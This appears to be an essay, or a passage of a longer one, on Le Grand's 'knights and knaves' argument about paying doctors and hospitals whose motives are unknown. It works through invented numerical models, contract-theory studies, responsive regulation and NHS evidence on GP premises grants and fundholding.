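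Even in this favourable example, some harm is likely. The hospital pays dedicated doctors bonuses for work they were already doing and pays somebody to measure it, when it could have spent that money on patients. The example also fits the 2003 premise better than the 1997 one. Le Grand stipulated that most of the doctors were knights and a few were knaves, so the mixture is known.

### How many knights can a hospital afford to lose?

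Le Grand did not think real knights would be so steady, because he shared Pettit's worry about the well-paid doctor and found Titmuss's argument about blood donors convincing.

Le Grand considered the reply that even if the bonus turns some knights into knaves, the new knaves will respond to it just as the old ones do. On this view, patients will be treated as well as ever as long as the bonus rewards the right things.

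Le Grand gave two answers. One was that there is "something distasteful" about a system that turns knights into knaves, because society regards altruism as morally better than self-interest and it seems perverse to encourage self-interest at the expense of altruism. This will persuade people who value doctors' good character for its own sake, but it may not persuade a patient waiting for a hip operation.

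His other answer was that the reply assumes performance pay can be based on an accurate measure that nobody can fiddle. Such measures are hard to build and maintain, so a converted knight will do only what the hospital measures, which may be much less than she used to do.

An invented example shows how much depends on this second answer. A hospital has ten doctors, eight knights and two knaves. If the hospital simply trusts them, each knight gives 10 units of care and each knave gives 4, for a total of 88. If the hospital could measure care perfectly, it could pay every doctor for 10 units and get 100, no matter how many knights had become knaves.

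Now suppose that the measure is imperfect, and that anyone who works for the bonus gives only 7 units. Let *s* be the share of the knights who convert. The knights who remain give 80(1 − *s*), the converts give 56*s* and the two original knaves give 14, so the total is

94 − 24*s*.

This is more than 88 only when *s* is below a quarter. The table shows the total for different numbers of converts, with separate columns for a perfect measure, the imperfect measure just described and a worse one.

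| Knights who convert | Doctors working for pay give 10 | They give 7 | They give 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 91 | 85 |
| 2 | 100 | 88 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 82 | 70 |
| 8 | 100 | 70 | 50 |

In the middle column, the bonus adds 3 units for each golfer and loses 3 for each convert, so the hospital does worse than under trust if converts outnumber golfers. In the last column, the bonus adds only 1 unit for each golfer and loses 5 for each convert, and a single conversion is enough to make trust the better policy.

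Le Grand's two worries are a problem only in combination. Conversion does not harm patients if the measure is perfect, and even the worst measure in the table works better than trust if nobody converts. A government that wants to use performance pay can therefore improve the measure or find a way of paying people that does not change their motives, and it does not need to succeed completely at either.

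The total also falls if a knight retires and the bonus attracts a knave to her job. Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, adds that severe penalties may deter virtuous people from entering a line of work.

Tena-Sánchez, drawing largely on Pettit, describes other ways in which rewards and punishments can backfire. Someone reading a valuable textbook in a public library does not normally think about whether they could steal it, and would feel guilty if they did. A large reward or punishment can bring such options to mind and start people calculating. A worker who watches the clock for fear of a heavy penalty may begin to notice when nobody is watching him. Honest staff also infer from new penalties that some of their colleagues must be cheating, which weakens their own reason to be honest. Staff whom managers treat as villains may start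 to act like villains. In business regulation, Bardach and Kagan found that firms could respond to heavy punishment by organising, sharing knowledge of loopholes and lobbying against the rules.

A new inspection regime could produce most of these effects without a bonus, so Le Grand's worry extends to monitoring and threats as well as pay.

Tena-Sánchez concludes that people who calculate their own advantage never comply better than people who are reasonably willing to comply, because there is nearly always a chance to cheat unseen. That is plausible for the eight knights, who give 10 units when trusted and 7 when they work for the bonus. But a hospital must also consider its golfers, who give more when paid for results.

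Pettit accepted that only evidence could show how often sanctions backfire. According to Coates, however, he thought the mere possibility of more non-compliance was enough reason to reject policies aimed at the worst-behaved. By the same reasoning, the possibility that the hospital employs golfers would be enough to reject trust. Possibility alone cannot settle the choice, which depends on how many knights convert and how much care each of them then withholds.

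### Making knights or finding them

If knave strategies are risky, a government might keep trusting people and try to make them more trustworthy. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who led what he called the communitarian movement, argued that people had become more concerned with their rights than with their responsibilities and needed re-education in civic virtue. Le Grand described this as turning knaves into knights, and complained that Etzioni was vague about how to do it.

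Le Grand himself suggested one method, legal welfare, which compels people to do their duty and also shows that society disapproves of underpaying workers or abandoning children. People may come to share that disapproval, though the fines at the Haifa nurseries seem to have had no such effect. Le Grand did not explain how a government could know in advance whether people would see a new law as a moral message or just as a new cost.

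The vagueness is a good reason not to rely on Etzioni's remedy, but a government may still have some control over the share of knights in a service, because employers can choose whom they hire. Geoffrey Brennan, another contributor to Goodin's volume, treated virtue as a resource that some people have more of than others, and argued that the people with the most should go into the jobs where it does the most good. In Coates's summary, Brennan proposed to do this by choosing the right "currency of reward". A university that wants people who love scholarship can reward its staff with things that scholars enjoy, and applicants who mainly want money will look elsewhere. Economists usually regard such perks as waste, and Brennan admitted that they might cost more than they were worth.

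Careful selection gives governments a way to raise the number of knights without educating or converting anybody, though it would not reform a golfer who already has a permanent post. Le Grand's 1997 argument does not account for this option.

### Designing for people who comply

Pettit (1996) also starts with selection. *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* asks how people should design institutions, given a suitably sophisticated theory of self-interest. Le Grand borrowed Pettit's warning about the well-paid doctor but not the accompanying advice to design first for people who are already inclined to comply and only then for those who are not.

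Tena-Sánchez sets out the advice in three steps. First, the designer should screen people and options before thinking about penalties. Courts, for example, let the parties to a case reject a juror who has an interest in the result. Nobody accuses the juror of anything, and the court avoids having to police someone with a strong temptation. Screening can also add options, such as a way for people to complain. Second, the designer should use mild rewards and penalties that do not imply that the staff are wicked and that, if possible, express confidence in them. Third, the designer should reserve severe penalties for people who repeatedly behave as knaves, and arrange them so that nobody else feels threatened or insulted.

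In Le Grand's hospital, this might mean checking references properly, forbidding consultants to send patients to clinics they own, and having colleagues discuss one another's results. The hospital would suspend or dismiss consultants only if they still played golf instead of working despite these measures.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite had worked out the last step in more detail in 1992, for governments that regulate businesses. Their approach, called responsive regulation, relies mainly on a pyramid of measures, with persuasion at the bottom and increasingly harsh penalties above it, up to the loss of a firm's licence. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up one level if the firm does not comply. If the firm then complies, the regulator goes back to treating it gently, whatever its record. Tena-Sánchez notes that a graduated scale works better than one drastic penalty, because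 officials are reluctant to use a drastic one for minor offences and so leave minor offences unpunished.

Tit for tat means starting with cooperation, punishing a breach, and forgiving once the other side cooperates again. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argued that this strategy makes sense whether one thinks firms obey the law out of self-interest or duty. A self-interested firm learns that cheating brings punishment and that the punishment stops when the cheating does, while a dutiful firm is never insulted by a threat it has done nothing to deserve.

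Responsive regulation is very close to what Le Grand was looking for, a policy that works whichever motive people have. But he wanted an arrangement that would suit knights and knaves alike, such as the grants for doctors' surgeries that he praised in the same article. Responsive regulation instead treats people according to how they behave, and the regulator does not need to know anyone's motives at the start. If the managers of the invented hospital leave the eight knights alone and put only the two golfers on performance pay, they get 80 units from the knights and 14 from the golfers, for a total of 94. Performance pay for everyone would yield the same total if no knights converted, but it would put the knights' motives at risk.

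Managers have to identify the consultants who play golf when they should be working, and a clever knave will look busy whenever someone is watching. So this approach also needs measurement, though noticing that a consultant is never in the building is easier than setting a fair price for everything a good consultant does.

Tena-Sánchez reports three limits on the approach, all raised by Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky. The regulator needs a range of penalties, and sometimes there are no suitable ones between a quiet word and closure. It needs to deal with the same people repeatedly, which is difficult when it oversees many small firms and seldom visits them. And it should not wait for a first failure that would be catastrophic or irreversible. Braithwaite accepted this last point, giving the example that a police marksman with a clear shot at a hijacker who has begun killing hostages should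 not try persuasion first. Similarly, a hospital that trusts a new surgeon until something goes wrong may learn of its mistake from a death, so it might supervise every new surgeon closely, including the knights.

There is some dispute over whether a frightening last resort helps at all. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeded twice as often as armed struggle and that a violent wing made it less effective. A big background threat therefore does not always make persuasion work better. But armed revolt is very different from suspending a consultant, so the finding has little bearing on hospitals. On his web page *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite lists several studies as evidence that the approach is effective, including a 2016 review of research on deterring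 corporate crime. *Regulatory Design, Trust, and Voluntary Compliance* is more cautious about the general idea and describes a significant gap in knowledge about how trust and regulation affect each other.

### What "robust" means

Le Grand defined robust strategies as those "robust to whatever assumption is made about human motivation". In a note, he distinguished this meaning from that of Goodin (1996), who used "robust" in *Institutions and Their Design* to describe institutions that can adapt to new situations.

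Goodin's later paper gives the example of John Locke's constitution for the colony of the Carolinas, which was to be "sacred and unalterable" for ever and made no provision for amendment. Goodin thought this was bound to backfire, since people who cannot alter a constitution will sooner or later scrap it. He quoted the jurist A. V. Dicey's remark that France's attempts at immutable constitutions had lasted about ten years each.

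A policy can be robust in one of these senses and not in the other. A law that pays hospitals a fixed bonus for an operation that helps patients passes Le Grand's test, because knights and knaves will both perform it. It fails Goodin's if a new drug makes the operation pointless and nobody can amend the law. A hospital that trusts its doctors and rewrites its rules every year can adapt to the new drug, but knaves can exploit its trust.

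Le Grand said his own idea was closer to what Goodin called "sensitivity to motivational complexity". The two are related, but the word "sensitivity" could mislead. The designer of a robust policy has to consider the variety of people's motives so that the results don't depend on which motives people have. Pettit's three steps and Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid also take account of that variety, but by treating people differently.

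Others have used "robust" for policies that work even in the worst conditions. *In Defense of Selfish Rationalism* (2010) applies the word to left-wing proposals that would succeed even if people's interests clashed irreconcilably, because such proposals could succeed in circumstances that seem inhospitable. This is a modern version of Hume's test. Le Grand needed more than this test because he denied that a policy that works on knaves always works on knights.

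Cowen's *Introduction* (2016) describes a broader approach, Mark Pennington's "robust political economy", which judges institutions by how well they deal with problems of knowledge as well as incentives. Le Grand's definition of robustness covers only motives, so a policy could meet it and still leave a hospital full of knights offering the wrong treatments because nobody there knows what patients need.

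### Could a policy fail the test?

Leigh found it quite reasonable that pay should suit both knights and knaves and called this part of the book "good, sensible stuff", but he was more interested in the half about users. It is hard to imagine anyone disagreeing with him, since everybody would like policies that work whatever people are like, and that may be a weakness in the argument. If "robust" just describes the lucky cases in which the interests of users and providers coincide, it doesn't help in cases where they differ, such as the care home owner's decision about a second night nurse.

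"Robust" can mean more than that, but only if somebody specifies what result the policy should produce, how much of it is enough and which mixtures of people it has to cope with. Suppose that the invented hospital needs 85 units of care. Trust delivers 88 with eight knights and two knaves, but only 82 with seven knights and three knaves. Performance pay that gets 7 units from anyone working for the bonus delivers enough if three of the eight knights start working for it, but too little if four do. A policy can therefore fail the test, and both policies fail here unless the managers can rule out the mixtures and conversions that would leave the hospital short of 85 units.

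The choice between two policies that both fall short also depends on how one compares them. If all ten doctors might be knaves, trust could yield as little as 40 units, while performance pay yields at least 70 even if every knight becomes a knave. Someone who wants the best result in the worst case should therefore return to Hume's position and choose performance pay, and Le Grand's point about conversion doesn't change that.

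Someone who wants to avoid a serious mistake would reach a different conclusion. Trust leaves the hospital 30 units worse off than performance pay if all ten doctors are knaves, and performance pay leaves it 30 units worse off than trust if all ten are knights and the bonus would turn them all into knaves. The two mistakes are equally bad on these invented figures, so there is good reason to look for a third policy. This standard seems closer to what Le Grand had in mind, since he thought both kinds of mistake were serious, but he never said which standard he was using.

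Le Grand also did not always distinguish between a policy's appeal to both knights and knaves and its results. He often recommended a scheme because it appealed to both, but such a scheme can still be bad for patients. A bonus for every scan, for example, would please a knave who wants the money and a knight who believes that scans save lives, and the hospital would end up doing far too many. To foresee this, its managers would have to ask how each kind of doctor would respond to the bonus, and how the knights might change after a few years of receiving it.

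## A simple model of paying providers whose motives are unknown

In the invented hospital with eight knights and two golfers, the amount of care each doctor gave was assumed. In practice, a doctor's effort depends on her pay and on how much she cares about her patients. A small model can show what happens when the state offers the same payment to doctors who differ in how much they care.

Suppose that care of quality *q* is worth £10*q* to a patient and costs the provider £*q*²/2 in time and effort, so that each improvement costs more than the one before. The best quality is 10, where care worth £100 costs £50. The state pays the provider £*p* for each unit of quality. This payment moves money from taxpayers to the provider without changing the total, so the only loss comes from quality below or above 10, and it equals £(*q* − 10)²/2.

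A knave compares the payment with her costs and stops improving care at *q* = *p*. A knight also counts the patient's benefit as if it were her own, so she keeps improving care until *q* = *p* + 10.

With no payment, the knight provides the right care and the knave provides none, a loss of £50. At *p* = 10 the knave provides the right care, but the knight provides 20 units, which are worth £200 and cost £200, also a loss of £50. She provides too much because the patient's benefit influences her twice, once through the payment and once through her concern for the patient. At *p* = 5 the knave provides 5 units and the knight 15, and each causes a loss of £12.50.

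If a share *k* of providers are knaves, the expected loss per provider is

*k*(10 − *p*)²/2 + (1 − *k*)*p*²/2,

which is lowest at *p* = 10*k*. The table shows the losses when one provider in five is a knave. The last column assumes that knights ignore pay and always provide 10 units, as in Le Grand's hospital example.

| Payment per unit | Loss from a knave | Loss from a knight | Expected loss | Expected loss if knights ignore pay |
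|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £50 | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| £2 | £32 | £2 | £8 | £6.40 |
| £5 | £12.50 | £12.50 | £12.50 | £2.50 |
| £10 | £0 | £50 | £40 | £0 |

Following Hume and treating everyone as a knave means paying £10. That is harmless if knights ignore pay, but if they respond to it as strongly as knaves do, it causes four times the loss of trusting everybody. Knights may instead respond half as strongly, providing 10 + *p*/2 units. The best payment is then £5, and paying £10 is exactly as bad as paying nothing.

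The £5 payment causes the same loss whatever the mixture of knights and knaves, so it fits the literal wording of Le Grand's definition of a robust policy. But a policy can fit that definition without working very well for either type. If knights respond fully to pay, for example, trust works better than the £5 payment whenever fewer than a quarter of providers are knaves.

The model also shows that a single payment works better when all providers have the same mix of motives than when some are knights and others are knaves. If every provider counted the patient's benefit at half its value, each would provide *p* + 5 units, and a payment of £5 would get the right quality from all of them. If half the providers are pure knights and half are pure knaves, the best single payment is still £5, but it leaves a loss of £12.50 per provider. The mixed motives in Le Grand's later evidence on professionals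 are therefore less of a problem for the state if the mix is similar from one professional to the next.

### A payment with a limit

A different payment rule leads both types to provide the ideal quality. The state pays £10 for each unit of quality up to the tenth and nothing after that. A knave provides 10 units, because each costs her no more than £10. A knight also stops at 10, because any further unit would cost her more than the patient gains and would bring her no money. The state doesn't need to know which providers are knights and which are knaves, or how many of each there are.

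The limit works only if the state can measure quality and knows how much of it a patient needs. Suppose care is worth only £5*q* to a patient with a minor complaint, for whom the best quality is 5. Both kinds of provider would still give this patient 10 units under the same rule. A doctor may be able to tell the two patients apart when the state cannot, which is a common reason for leaving decisions to doctors.

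Gaynor, Mehta and Richards-Shubik applied the same general idea, a payment rate that changes with the amount provided, to an expensive drug for American dialysis patients. In *Optimal Contracting with Altruistic Agents* (2023), they used insurance claims to estimate how much providers differed in altruism and in costs, neither of which the government could observe. In their simulations, the best contracts eliminated medically excessive doses and produced gains of about $300 million a year.

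### Hospitals that care and hospitals that don't

The state has a harder problem when nobody can check the quality of care. In *Contracting for health services when patient demand does not reflect quality*, Chalkley and Malcomson (1998) considered hospitals that do not lose patients when their care is poor. They found that the best contract depends on whether the hospital is entirely self-interested or cares about its patients. They had explained the reasoning without mathematics in *Contracts and Competition in the NHS* (1995).

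A self-interested hospital will skimp on any quality that nobody can verify. The health authority, which buys the treatment, can remove the temptation by reimbursing the hospital's actual costs, but the hospital then has no reason to economise. Chalkley and Malcomson saw no contract that would solve both problems without auditing the care itself. If the authority prioritises keeping costs down, it should pay a lump sum plus a fixed price for each patient. The price should reflect what the treatment is worth at the quality the hospital will deliver, which may be lower than the authority would like.

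A fully benevolent hospital would spend a fixed budget on its patients as the authority wished. If the authority knows how many patients will need treatment, it can give the hospital that budget. But if more patients arrive than expected, the hospital may have to close wards before the end of the year, and if fewer arrive, it keeps money that could have paid for care elsewhere.

Paying the hospital the cost of good treatment for every patient creates a new problem, even though it seems to solve this one. A benevolent hospital always wants more money for its patients, and it can get more by treating extra patients a little too cheaply. Chalkley and Malcomson therefore recommended a fixed sum plus a payment for each patient, up to a maximum number. Even a hospital full of knights needs this limit, because its staff do not see what other hospitals could do with the money.

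Most hospitals probably lie between these extremes. The authority should usually reimburse a partly benevolent hospital for some of its costs, accepting a little waste in return for better care. A self-interested hospital that fears for its reputation may behave much like a partly benevolent one, so the authority may not need to know which it is dealing with.

Chalkley and Malcomson cited evidence that hospitals respond to how they are paid. In 1983 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, switched from reimbursing hospitals' costs to paying them fixed prices. The cost of a hospital stay, which had been rising by about 2 per cent a year, fell by about 2 per cent a year in the years immediately afterwards. Chalkley and Malcomson called this suggestive, since other things may have changed too. It is also poor evidence about motives, because even a benevolent hospital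 would have to cut its costs if fixed prices left it with less money.

They left one problem for future research. Suppose hospitals bid for a contract and the authority cannot tell which are benevolent. A self-interested hospital can offer a lower price because it plans to provide worse care. Benevolent hospitals must then either lower their own standards or lose the contract.

### When the payer cannot observe altruism

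Jack (2005), in *Purchasing health care services from providers with unknown altruism*, examined how to pay doctors when their altruism varies and only they know how altruistic they are. The payer makes each doctor bear a share of the cost of treatment, and ideally this share is larger for more altruistic doctors. A doctor who gives the patient's benefit a tenth of its full weight will make the right decisions if she bears a tenth of the cost, because she then compares a tenth of the benefit with a tenth of the cost. A doctor who gives it half its full weight should bear half the cost.

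No single share is likely to suit all these doctors. Jack showed that the payer can sometimes do better by offering several cost-sharing schemes and letting doctors choose. The theory could explain why British fund-holding in the 1990s let family doctors choose whether to hold a budget. An earlier version of Jack's paper applied the theory to specialists' pay in Australian hospitals.

A choice of contracts only sometimes helps, and in the simple model above it doesn't. The state would like knights to take a salary with no payment for quality, and knaves to take a smaller salary plus £10 a unit. But the £10 payment is worth £50 to a knave and £150 to a knight, who provides more units and also values the extra care, so a salary gap large enough to make the knight give up the payment would make the knave give it up too.

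Choice can work better when doctors differ in other ways. Barash (2024), in *Should Physicians Choose Their Reimbursement Rate?*, estimated the altruism, costs and productivity of Norwegian family doctors from their responses to a sudden rise in fees. In Barash's model, more altruistic doctors have less scope to respond to higher fees, which puts them between the knights in the simple model and those in Le Grand's hospital. Barash then simulated a menu of ten contracts, some with higher hourly fees and others with higher payments per registered patient. The menu achieved 61 per cent of the improvement that would be possible if the regulator knew every doctor's type, while the best single contract achieved less than half.

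Barash valued the gain from the menu at about $88 million a year, mostly from more intensive treatment by doctors with low altruism and high costs. The menu's advantage seemed to depend on some doctors having both traits, which might not be the case in another country or among hospital specialists.

Liu and Ma (2013), in *Health insurance, treatment plan, and delegation to altruistic physician*, found conditions under which a single contract would suit doctors with different degrees of altruism. They assumed that a doctor must expect at least to break even, whereas Jack had allowed doctors to lose money. They also assumed that a doctor can commit to a treatment plan before she knows how ill her patients will be. The insurer then designs the contract for the least altruistic doctor.

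Suppose that this doctor gives patients' benefits a tenth of their full weight, and that the right care for a group of patients will cost £1,000 on average. The insurer gives her a lump sum of £100 and makes her pay a tenth of the actual cost. She chooses the right care and breaks even. A doctor who gives patients' benefits half their full weight might prefer a more generous plan costing £1,400. But her share would be £140, which is more than the lump sum, so she settles for the same plan as the less altruistic doctor.

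This contract restrains the more altruistic doctor through her budget, much as the limit on payment restrained the knight. It fails if she can't commit herself in advance. Once she has received the lump sum and is facing a sick patient, she will want to give the more generous treatment. She foresees that this would leave her with a deficit, so she turns the contract down. To keep doctors like her, the insurer has to offer other contracts, under which most doctors make a profit and some patients get the wrong treatment.

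Liu and Ma suggested that insurers could encourage commitment by issuing treatment guidelines and renewing contracts only with doctors whose total costs stay below a threshold. But their single contract works only for doctors who care at least a little about patients. A complete knave would keep the lump sum and provide no treatment, so the contract doesn't protect patients from the people Hume worried about most.

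### When to put up with dishonesty

A provider may lie about patients as well as neglect them. Alger and Ma (2003), in *Moral hazard, insurance, and some collusion*, studied an insurer that relies on doctors to report whether patients are ill. Treatment makes up for only part of what a sick patient loses, so good insurance should also pay the patient cash. The cash gives a dishonest doctor and a healthy patient a reason to invent an illness. The doctor carries out a useless treatment and collects the patient's gain as a side payment.

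The insurer can stop the fraud by withholding the cash. Patients who really fall ill are then worse insured, and the insurer partly compensates them by providing treatment beyond the point where it is worth its cost. Alger and Ma proved that a contract that deters all fraud has to be the one the insurer would use if every doctor were dishonest, even if hardly any are. If the insurer offered honest doctors a better contract with cash payments, dishonest doctors would choose it too and file false claims.

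The alternative is to keep paying some cash and tolerate the fraud. This costs less than giving every sick patient worse insurance when dishonest doctors are rare, but once they are common enough, the false claims cost so much that deterrence is better. Alger and Ma proved this for cases where nearly all doctors are honest or nearly all are dishonest. For the cases in between, they could prove that a single cutoff separates the two policies only by assuming that the insurer offers everyone the same contract.

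Even an insurer that tolerates fraud should reduce the cash somewhat to make lying less profitable, so patients of honest doctors lose a little if there is any chance that a doctor is dishonest. The best payment in the simple model also changes gradually as the share of knaves rises from zero. But once Alger and Ma's insurer switches to deterring fraud, the exact share of dishonest doctors no longer affects the contract.

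This is a good argument against always designing for the worst people, but it does not concern knights as Le Grand defined them. Alger and Ma's honest doctors tell the truth about illness and otherwise maximise their profits, so they could be law-abiding knaves. Alger and Ma preferred this assumption partly because an outsider can in principle check whether a patient is ill, but nobody can reliably check a doctor's intentions. Their result therefore supports trusting people's honesty more directly than trusting their altruism.

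### Contracts that change the providers

In all these models a provider's motives are fixed, but Le Grand feared that payment would crowd out altruism. The simple model can include this effect. With twelve knights and three knaves, a payment of £2 reduces the total loss from £150 to £120. But if one knight becomes a knave, that provider supplies 2 units instead of 12, which adds £30 to the loss and cancels the whole benefit of the payment.

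At £10 a unit, conversion would help, because a former knight would provide 10 units instead of 20. If the payment also stops at the tenth unit, conversion makes no difference to patients. Payment is therefore most dangerous when it is large enough to change people's motives but too small to buy good care from the knaves it creates.

These calculations assume that the state can measure everything that matters about care. In another 1998 article, *Contracting for Health Services with Unmonitored Quality*, Chalkley and Malcomson let the payer vary a hospital's income with the number of patients treated, their total cost and the number of people seeking treatment. If quality has many dimensions, such as surgery, nursing and food, these three controls are not enough to get every dimension right.

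Payment also affects who applies for the job. In *Incentives and Workers' Motivation in the Public Sector*, Delfgaauw and Dur (2004) modelled a labour market with dedicated workers, who enjoy serving the public, and two kinds of self-interested worker, regular and lazy. A public agency that cannot verify effort may want to hire only dedicated workers. But lazy workers find an unsupervised job very attractive, so the agency may be unable to keep them out, and they may take the dedicated workers' places. Trusting staff can therefore increase the share of knaves among them without changing anyone's motives.

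Lazy workers may join even when the agency can verify effort. An agency that needs more staff than there are dedicated workers can offer two jobs, one demanding and one easy but badly paid. The easy job appeals to lazy workers but not much to dedicated ones, so the agency can pay dedicated workers less for the demanding job. An agency minimising its costs will therefore prefer to combine dedicated staff with lazy staff rather than with regular staff.

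Delfgaauw and Dur compared this prediction with a long-running survey of people who left high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Among those whose first job was private and whose last was public, 50 per cent agreed that they were lazy at times, compared with 40 per cent of those who had moved the other way. About 46 per cent of people who started and finished in the same sector agreed, whether that sector was public or private. The survey therefore provides no evidence that public employees are lazier overall, and people have many other reasons for changing sector.

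A Dutch survey from 2002 fits the theory for central government but not for schools. Among people who moved from private employment into central government, 16 per cent gave workload as a main reason for leaving their previous job, compared with under 2 per cent of those who moved out. In education, the figures were 15 per cent for those who moved in and 35 per cent for those who moved out. Delfgaauw and Dur suggested that a shortage of teachers might explain the difference, or that their model does not apply to every public job.

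Doctors may also choose where to work according to how much good they can do. Delfgaauw (2007) modelled a free health service alongside private practice, with doctors who differ in altruism. Rich patients buy good treatment privately, so the public service treats the poorer ones. Altruistic doctors prefer the public service because they can make a bigger difference to its patients' welfare. In this model, the public service therefore attracts knights without the government having to identify them or pay them more.

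## Policies meant to suit both motives

Economists who model doctors' pay look for rules that work with both knights and knaves. In the 1997 article, Le Grand gave four practical examples of robust policies. Two were schemes the NHS already ran for general practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors, and the others were proposals for funding care and pensions in old age. In 2018 he and a colleague made a similar case for public services controlled by their staff.

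### Surgeries that belong to the doctor

Unlike hospital doctors, GPs never became NHS employees. Most practices belong to partners who run them as small businesses and rent or buy their own premises, according to the Institute for Government's *Delivering general practice estate fit for purpose* (2024). In the early 1990s, the NHS's cost rent scheme paid a GP who bought new premises an annual sum roughly equal to the interest on a mortgage for the full price, however she had raised the money. The NHS also offered GPs who owned their surgeries grants of up to two-thirds of the cost of improvements.

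A GP who takes part gets better rooms for her patients, which appeals to a knight, and a more valuable building, which appeals to a knave. Suppose an extra consulting room costs £60,000, of which the grant covers £40,000. If the room adds £45,000 to the value of the building, the GP spends £20,000 and gains £25,000 overall, so even a complete knave will build it. But if she spends the same money on soundproofing that adds only £15,000, she loses £5,000, which a knight might accept but a knave would not. The grant therefore suits both motives only when the improvements patients want are also the ones property buyers want.

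Le Grand called the schemes very successful and thought their double appeal was the reason. His evidence was a 1992 review by Hambros Bank for the Department of Health, which found that spending through the two schemes was £6,500 a year per GP. In health centres, which the health authority owned, spending on maintaining and refurbishing GPs' rooms was only £620 per GP.

The tenfold gap is weak evidence about motives, because the two groups of doctors worked under different rules. Hambros compared doctors whom the NHS paid to build with doctors in health centres, who were not allowed to. The minister Stephen Dorrell explained in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1991) that GPs in health centres had to agree not to make structural alterations, and that the cost rent scheme did not apply to them unless they bought the building. The figures also measure spending, much of it public money, and not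 whether patients got better care.

A better test would have offered the same grants to tenants and owners. A tenant who improves her surgery gets a pleasanter place to work but no capital gain, so her response to a grant would have shown how much ownership mattered. Hambros recommended something similar, proposing that GPs in health centres pay a commercial rent in return for a formal lease and become eligible for improvement grants. According to Hansard (1993), the government accepted these proposals and aimed to start in April 1994. Le Grand's article describes the grants as open only to owners and gives no later figures.

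The schemes also used public money to help doctors acquire private property. If a surgery cost £200,000 and the interest rate was 8 per cent, the NHS would pay the GP £16,000 a year. After twenty years it would have paid £320,000 without owning the building, while the GP could sell it and keep any increase in its value. But the NHS would otherwise have had to pay rent to another landlord or interest on its own borrowing, so not all of the £320,000 was wasted. The NHS gave up control of the building and any increase in its value.

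The basic arrangement has survived. Partnerships still own most family doctors' premises, according to Wessex LMCs, which represents GPs in southern England. The NHS pays the partnerships a "notional" rent based on the market. Cost rents are now rare. NHS England's *Guide to the changes to primary care premises policy* refers to minimum periods of use, which stop a practice from taking a grant and promptly selling the building for flats. It also refers to periods of reduced rent, so that the NHS does not pay full rent on space it has already helped to build.

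### A budget the practice could keep

Under fundholding, which ran from 1991 to 1999, larger practices could volunteer to hold a budget for prescriptions and for certain planned operations. A practice that spent less than its budget could keep the surplus as long as it used the money to benefit patients. Le Grand thought this would appeal to both motives. If the practice hired another nurse, for example, patients would get more attention and the doctors would have less work. The partners could not pay themselves from the surplus, but Dusheiko, Gravelle and colleagues (2003) noted in *The Effects of Budgets on Doctors Behaviour* that the partners could spend it on their premises and perhaps make a capital gain when they sold them.

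Dusheiko and colleagues modelled GPs who care about both their patients and their practice's income. Holding a budget made it more expensive for such a GP to send a patient to hospital. If an operation cost £1,000, a fundholder gave up £1,000 of possible surplus. Practices outside the scheme shared a health authority budget with about a hundred others, so each in effect bore about £10 of the cost. After 1999, new local bodies covering about 21 practices held the money, so each practice in effect bore about £48. The model predicts that a practice will send fewer patients for surgery while it holds its own budget, and more after it loses that budget.

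This was difficult to test because the government had rejected any coordinated evaluation, claiming that asking academics for advice was a sign of weakness. Practices had also volunteered for the scheme, so those that joined may have sent fewer patients to hospital anyway. Dusheiko and colleagues got round this problem by studying what happened when the government abolished fundholding. They followed more than 7,000 English practices for two years before abolition and two years after, and measured how the gap between fundholders and other practices changed. A national drive to shorten waiting lists, for instance, should have affected both groups alike and left the gap unchanged.

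In 1997/8 fundholders had 3.44 fewer planned admissions per 1,000 patients than comparable practices outside the scheme. The average for all practices was about 61.5. By 2000/1, when all practices worked under the same rules, the gap had shrunk to 1.48. Dusheiko and colleagues attributed the 57 per cent of the gap that had disappeared to the budget, and the rest to differences between practices that had volunteered and those that had not. They concluded that fundholding had reduced planned admissions by about 3.3 per cent. Comparing the two groups only in 1997/8 would have overstated the effect by about three-quarters.

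Two further findings support the estimate. Fundholders did not pay for emergency admissions, and the gap in those hardly changed, so the rise in planned admissions is unlikely to reflect a general trend among former fundholders. Fundholders also reduced planned admissions slightly further in the scheme's last year, when they knew they could spend their accumulated surpluses over the following four years. The published version of the research, *The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors* (Dusheiko, Gravelle and Jacobs, 2005), estimated that abolition raised former fundholders' planned admissions by between 3.5 and 5.1 per cent.

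In the 2003 estimates, the budget cut admissions by 6.2 per cent among the first four waves of fundholders but by only 1.2 per cent among the last three. Early fundholders may have been more enterprising, and they received more generous budgets. Howard Stoate, a doctor and Labour MP, told Parliament in 1997 that many GPs had joined only because they felt they had to, which could explain why later fundholders responded less.

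These results show that GPs responded to the budget, but not why. A knight might send fewer patients to hospital to pay for a physiotherapist at the surgery, while a knave might do it to pay for an extension to the building, which she owns. For Le Grand's purposes, this difference in motive hardly matters if the operations were unnecessary. If patients needed them, the scheme gave both kinds of doctor a reason to let some patients down, even though the knight would be doing it to help other patients.

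Patients seem to have noticed the pressure to economise. In a 1998 survey of 4,441 patients of 60 practices, Dusheiko, Gravelle and Yu (2007), in *The impact of budgets for gatekeeping physicians on patient satisfaction*, found that fundholders' patients were less satisfied with their GP's willingness to refer them to a specialist and more likely to think their doctor was more concerned about keeping costs down. The probability of a patient being at least very satisfied overall was about 7 percentage points lower in fundholding practices, though the margin of error ran from 1 to 14 points. But fundholders did better on several measures of how they delivered care, and their patients were happier with the practice's extra non-medical services, where one would expect a surplus to go.

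Practices could also increase their surplus by getting a larger budget. In the early years, health authorities based a new fundholder's budget on how many patients the practice had sent to hospital in the year before it joined. Croxson, Propper and Perkins (2001), in *Do doctors respond to financial incentives*, examined admissions from almost sixty practices in North West Anglia over four years. Planned admissions rose by about 10 per cent in the year before a practice joined and fell by a similar amount in the following year. Because the NHS budget was fixed, the extra money left less for patients elsewhere.

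A knight who cares most about her own patients has as much reason as a knave to inflate their budget, just as a benevolent hospital will treat extra patients to bring in more money. Le Grand's two labels don't specify whom a knight wants to help, and a scheme that suits both a knight and a knave in the same practice can still harm people registered with another practice nearby.

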